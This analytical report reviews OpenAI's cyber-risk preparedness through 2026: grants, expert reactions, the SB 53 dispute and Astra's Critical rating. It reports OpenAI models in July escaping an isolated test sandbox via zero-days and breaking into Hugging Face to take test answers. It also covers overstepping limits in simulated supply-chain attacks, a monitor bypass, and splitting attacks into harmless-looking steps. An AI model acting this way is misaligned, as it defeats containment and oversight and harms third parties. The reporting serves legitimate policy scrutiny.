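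The December post mentioned security grants without giving an amount. In February, OpenAI committed $10 million through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which dates from 2023. The money comes as API credits for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first recipients as Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* for subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. That could help hospitals and water utilities with small security budgets, but it is also a way to bring OpenAI new customers.

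Of the initiatives OpenAI announced in December, the Frontier Risk Council has the least public evidence of progress. OpenAI said the council would bring experienced defenders together with its own teams to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse, and promised to share more soon. It does not appear to have named any members since. The February system card lists several of the December initiatives but not the council, and OpenAI's main announcements about trusted access from February to August do not mention it either. The council may have met privately, but outsiders can't tell who advised OpenAI on that boundary or whether the company followed the advice.

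OpenAI also promised to develop a shared understanding of how attackers might use AI, working through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI companies. It repeated this commitment in February without describing any results. Cooperation matters because an attacker OpenAI bans can move to another company's model.

### How much defenders have gained

The most useful published figure comes from April 2026, when OpenAI reported that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities since its recent launch. Each fix removed a serious weakness, but the word "contributed" leaves the agent's share of the work unclear, and OpenAI did not estimate how many of the flaws people would have found anyway.

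Later figures are mostly counts of discovered flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of the browser's protective layers. Google has fixed a high-severity flaw found in this work. According to Shao, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. The exploits could give complete control of a machine to someone who already had ordinary access to it.

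These numbers show that the models can be extremely useful to defenders, but finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Hundreds of reports at once could also overwhelm the people who write the patches. The figures don't measure what the access program has achieved, since a few researchers with early access could have produced them. The evidence from participants is mostly anecdotal. For example, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many attacks the program has prevented.

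### The risks that remain

OpenAI listed several weaknesses when it launched the system in February. Reviewing the many false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Experts disagree about how to label some requests. Bad actors might pass the vetting, the company that checks identities might make a mistake, and banned users might return under new names.

A more basic problem is that an attacker might split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. Better accuracy on single requests would not solve this, because the monitor could correctly label every step low-risk and still miss the campaign. OpenAI called the risk "under-studied". Tracking accounts over time should help, but only if something in the sequence looks suspicious enough to count against the account.

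Failures in vetting have also become more serious. An impostor who got into the program in February gained fewer interruptions from a general-purpose model. One who reached Daybreak Red in August gained a specialist model that completed 95% of advanced requests. In response to such risks, OpenAI has tightened the rules for its most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Organizations that use it through the API need separate approval and can connect only from approved internet addresses.

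## How security researchers and policy observers responded, and what followed

Reporters covering the December 2025 warning mostly quoted people from companies that sell security products or services. These sources accepted OpenAI's forecast but disagreed about how much it should worry organizations that already had good defenses. Two months later, AI policy groups criticized OpenAI more harshly, accusing it of ignoring its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

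### Reactions in December 2025

Michael Bell, founder and chief executive of Suzu Labs, gave the least reassuring response. He called OpenAI's scenario feasible in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* and predicted that attackers would use such methods at scale.

Jon Abbott, co-founder and chief executive of ThreatAware, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that the barrier to entry for criminals had been "dramatically lowered". He spoke as if models with High capability already existed, which OpenAI had not claimed. In ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, he recommended user awareness, multi-factor authentication and ordinary security controls, and saw little point in advanced defenses without them.

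Allan Liska, a threat intelligence analyst at Recorded Future, warned against hype in SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*. Liska agreed that states and criminals were using AI more, but said organizations with good security practices could handle the resulting threats. "That may change in the future," Liska added. The caution is more credible because Recorded Future sells information about threats, which gave Liska a commercial reason to play them up. Anthropic had already reported, a month earlier, that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate a spying campaign against 30 organizations.

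John Carberry, chief marketing officer at Xcape, compared OpenAI's plan to a standard defense-in-depth strategy, in which several layers of protection back each other up, and was glad that it didn't rely on "magical filters". Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, was more concerned with AI agents. She wanted organizations to monitor what agents do, control their access and list which actions they may take.

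The OECD's monitor of AI incidents filed the warning as a "hazard", its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. This classification is little evidence of expert opinion, because the explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* is AI-generated and the OECD says the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

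Independent researchers and policy institutes seem to have said little about the warning at the time. A related piece from the research firm Forrester, *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, discusses the reports AI companies publish about misuse of their products. Forrester considered these reports partly marketing but still valuable, because only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models. That reasoning applies less well to OpenAI's December post, which contained a forecast and two test scores and so gave defenders much less to act on than a description of a real attack would have.

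### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February.

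The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place safeguards that its own framework required and that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and at that level the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

OpenAI disputed the second step. It had already written in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card that the framework's wording "is ambiguous". It explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy, and a spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with the law.

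The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. The rules are in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model that can hack and also act autonomously might escape the company's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI could have added an autonomy condition there, since it limited the neighboring rule on misuse to external deployment.

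OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could plausibly arise. If this risk arises only when a model has both hacking skill and autonomy, staff don't need to guard against it in a model without autonomy.

However, the framework already covers that argument. Before a release that needs safeguards, OpenAI compiles a safeguards report, which can include the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would have to support the claim with evidence, and its Safety Advisory Group would judge whether that was enough. OpenAI reads a lack of autonomy as removing the safeguards requirement, but under the framework's text it is one way of meeting it.

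Long before the dispute, at least one outside reader had understood the rule much as the Midas Project later did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published by Zach Stein-Perlman in April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, read the documents after the release and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

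Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same document, it wrote that the model's cyber-range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

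OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to two abilities that overlap heavily. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate attacks from end to end, but it resolved its doubts about long-range autonomy by assuming the model lacked it. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realize a High-level threat, and it gives a cyberattack as its example. The definition includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, so a model could be able to automate attacks without having long-range autonomy, but OpenAI didn't make that argument in the card.

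The complaint also has a weak point, because the disputed rule concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, and releasing the model to the public would not by itself break it. But OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring all internal use of its Codex coding tool through standard setups, which suggests that internal use was extensive, and its published defense relied on autonomy rather than scale. It also conceded that this monitoring worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks, so if the rule applied, OpenAI probably did not meet it.

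OpenAI had some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behavior. But it found that, when told to sabotage AI research, the model did so better than any it had tested before. Apollo noted that such gains weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do, and OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy.

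A violation of SB 53 could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no ruling on the complaint. In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the framework in a future version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) shows that the company was still preparing another version in mid-August.

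### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI described the attack in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable research prototype. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests.

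The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could install software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory. The models found and exploited a zero-day flaw in that program, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more zero-day flaws to break into its servers, and took the solutions from a live database. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff later said that the models had worked together through message boards.

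The February defense was now much harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who said the models "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI's own report also weakened the defense. A day before it disclosed its part in the break-in, the company wrote that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed.

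None of this proves that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older and weaker model. Whether a test run counts as "large-scale internal deployment" is also debatable. But the incident closely resembled the scenario the framework gives as the reason for the rule, in which a skilled and autonomous model gets past the sandbox meant to contain it. Because the test required OpenAI to reduce refusals, safety depended mostly on containment and monitoring. A report on misalignment safeguards would have examined both, and they are similar to what Kelley had recommended in December.

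The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already built a Critical model. Calvin thought it "looks awfully like" the prototype met the definition. Johnston agreed but thought this could be disputed, because one part of the definition requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" and the known exploits might not qualify. The other part, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets, seems a closer match. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had described the environment they escaped from as "highly isolated".

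OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. In August, it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, without explaining how the break-in affected that assessment. It did not name the prototype, which it had deactivated and never intended to release.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development that had played no part in the break-in. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and alert staff to risky actions.

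This pause was narrower than the full halt to development described in the framework, though OpenAI could argue that it was specifying the required safeguards at the same time. But OpenAI had also written there that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and it was still working on the update eleven days after the announcement. By then it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

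OpenAI later rated Astra as Critical and released it in September as GPT-6 Astra. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, the model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In another test, it found two zero-day flaws on its own. It also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. These results are much stronger evidence than OpenAI had when it first applied the High label, although two or three successes still fall short of "many" critical systems.

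Outside tests support the claim of a large advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on the same benchmark in February. On separate tests using real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from Sol's 17%, but neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite".

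Evidence conflicts on whether Astra is better behaved than its predecessor. OpenAI reported that it was much less likely than Sol to bypass restrictions. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's summary of its September findings. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Both results could be correct, since a model can respect explicit restrictions more often and still take drastic action when it has no explicit restrictions.

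### How the December opinions held up

AISI's most striking result came on 1 December 2026, almost a year after the warning. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The designers of the hardest network, Zero Energy, did not plant any route for an attacker to find. They also put the network through a security design review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

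AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into this network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would have had about a 3% chance of happening if its true success rate were only 75%. OpenAI's cyber range had required only one success per scenario, so the improvement in reliability is as important as the harder target.

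The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, but the test conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result therefore doesn't show whether defenders would have caught the intrusion, or whether Fouad Matin's December reassurance about defended networks still holds. Hugging Face did detect and stop OpenAI's models in July, but only after they had reached its database.

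An attacker using the public version would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, which is difficult but possible. In February, AISI took about ten hours to develop a general method of bypassing the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. With up to 200 tries per request, the method worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI says Astra resists 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

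One week before the Zero Energy result, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attacks criminals carried out with AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined tools designed for authorized security testing with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

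Abbott's view held up best. AI had made attacks cheaper, and basic protections still stopped most of them. Bell was right about scale, but most of the attacks that spread were less sophisticated than those in OpenAI's warning. Liska's judgment was sound at the time and still described most real attacks eleven months later. Carberry described OpenAI's plan accurately, but layers of safeguards against malicious customers did little in July, when the attackers were OpenAI's own models in a test with many of those layers switched off.

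The two British findings are compatible, because the NCSC was observing ordinary criminals while AISI was testing what one of the strongest available models could do without its safeguards. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

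How long the two pictures differ depends partly on how quickly open models catch up, because anyone can run them without a company monitoring their use. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models could match the September version of Astra between January and April 2027.
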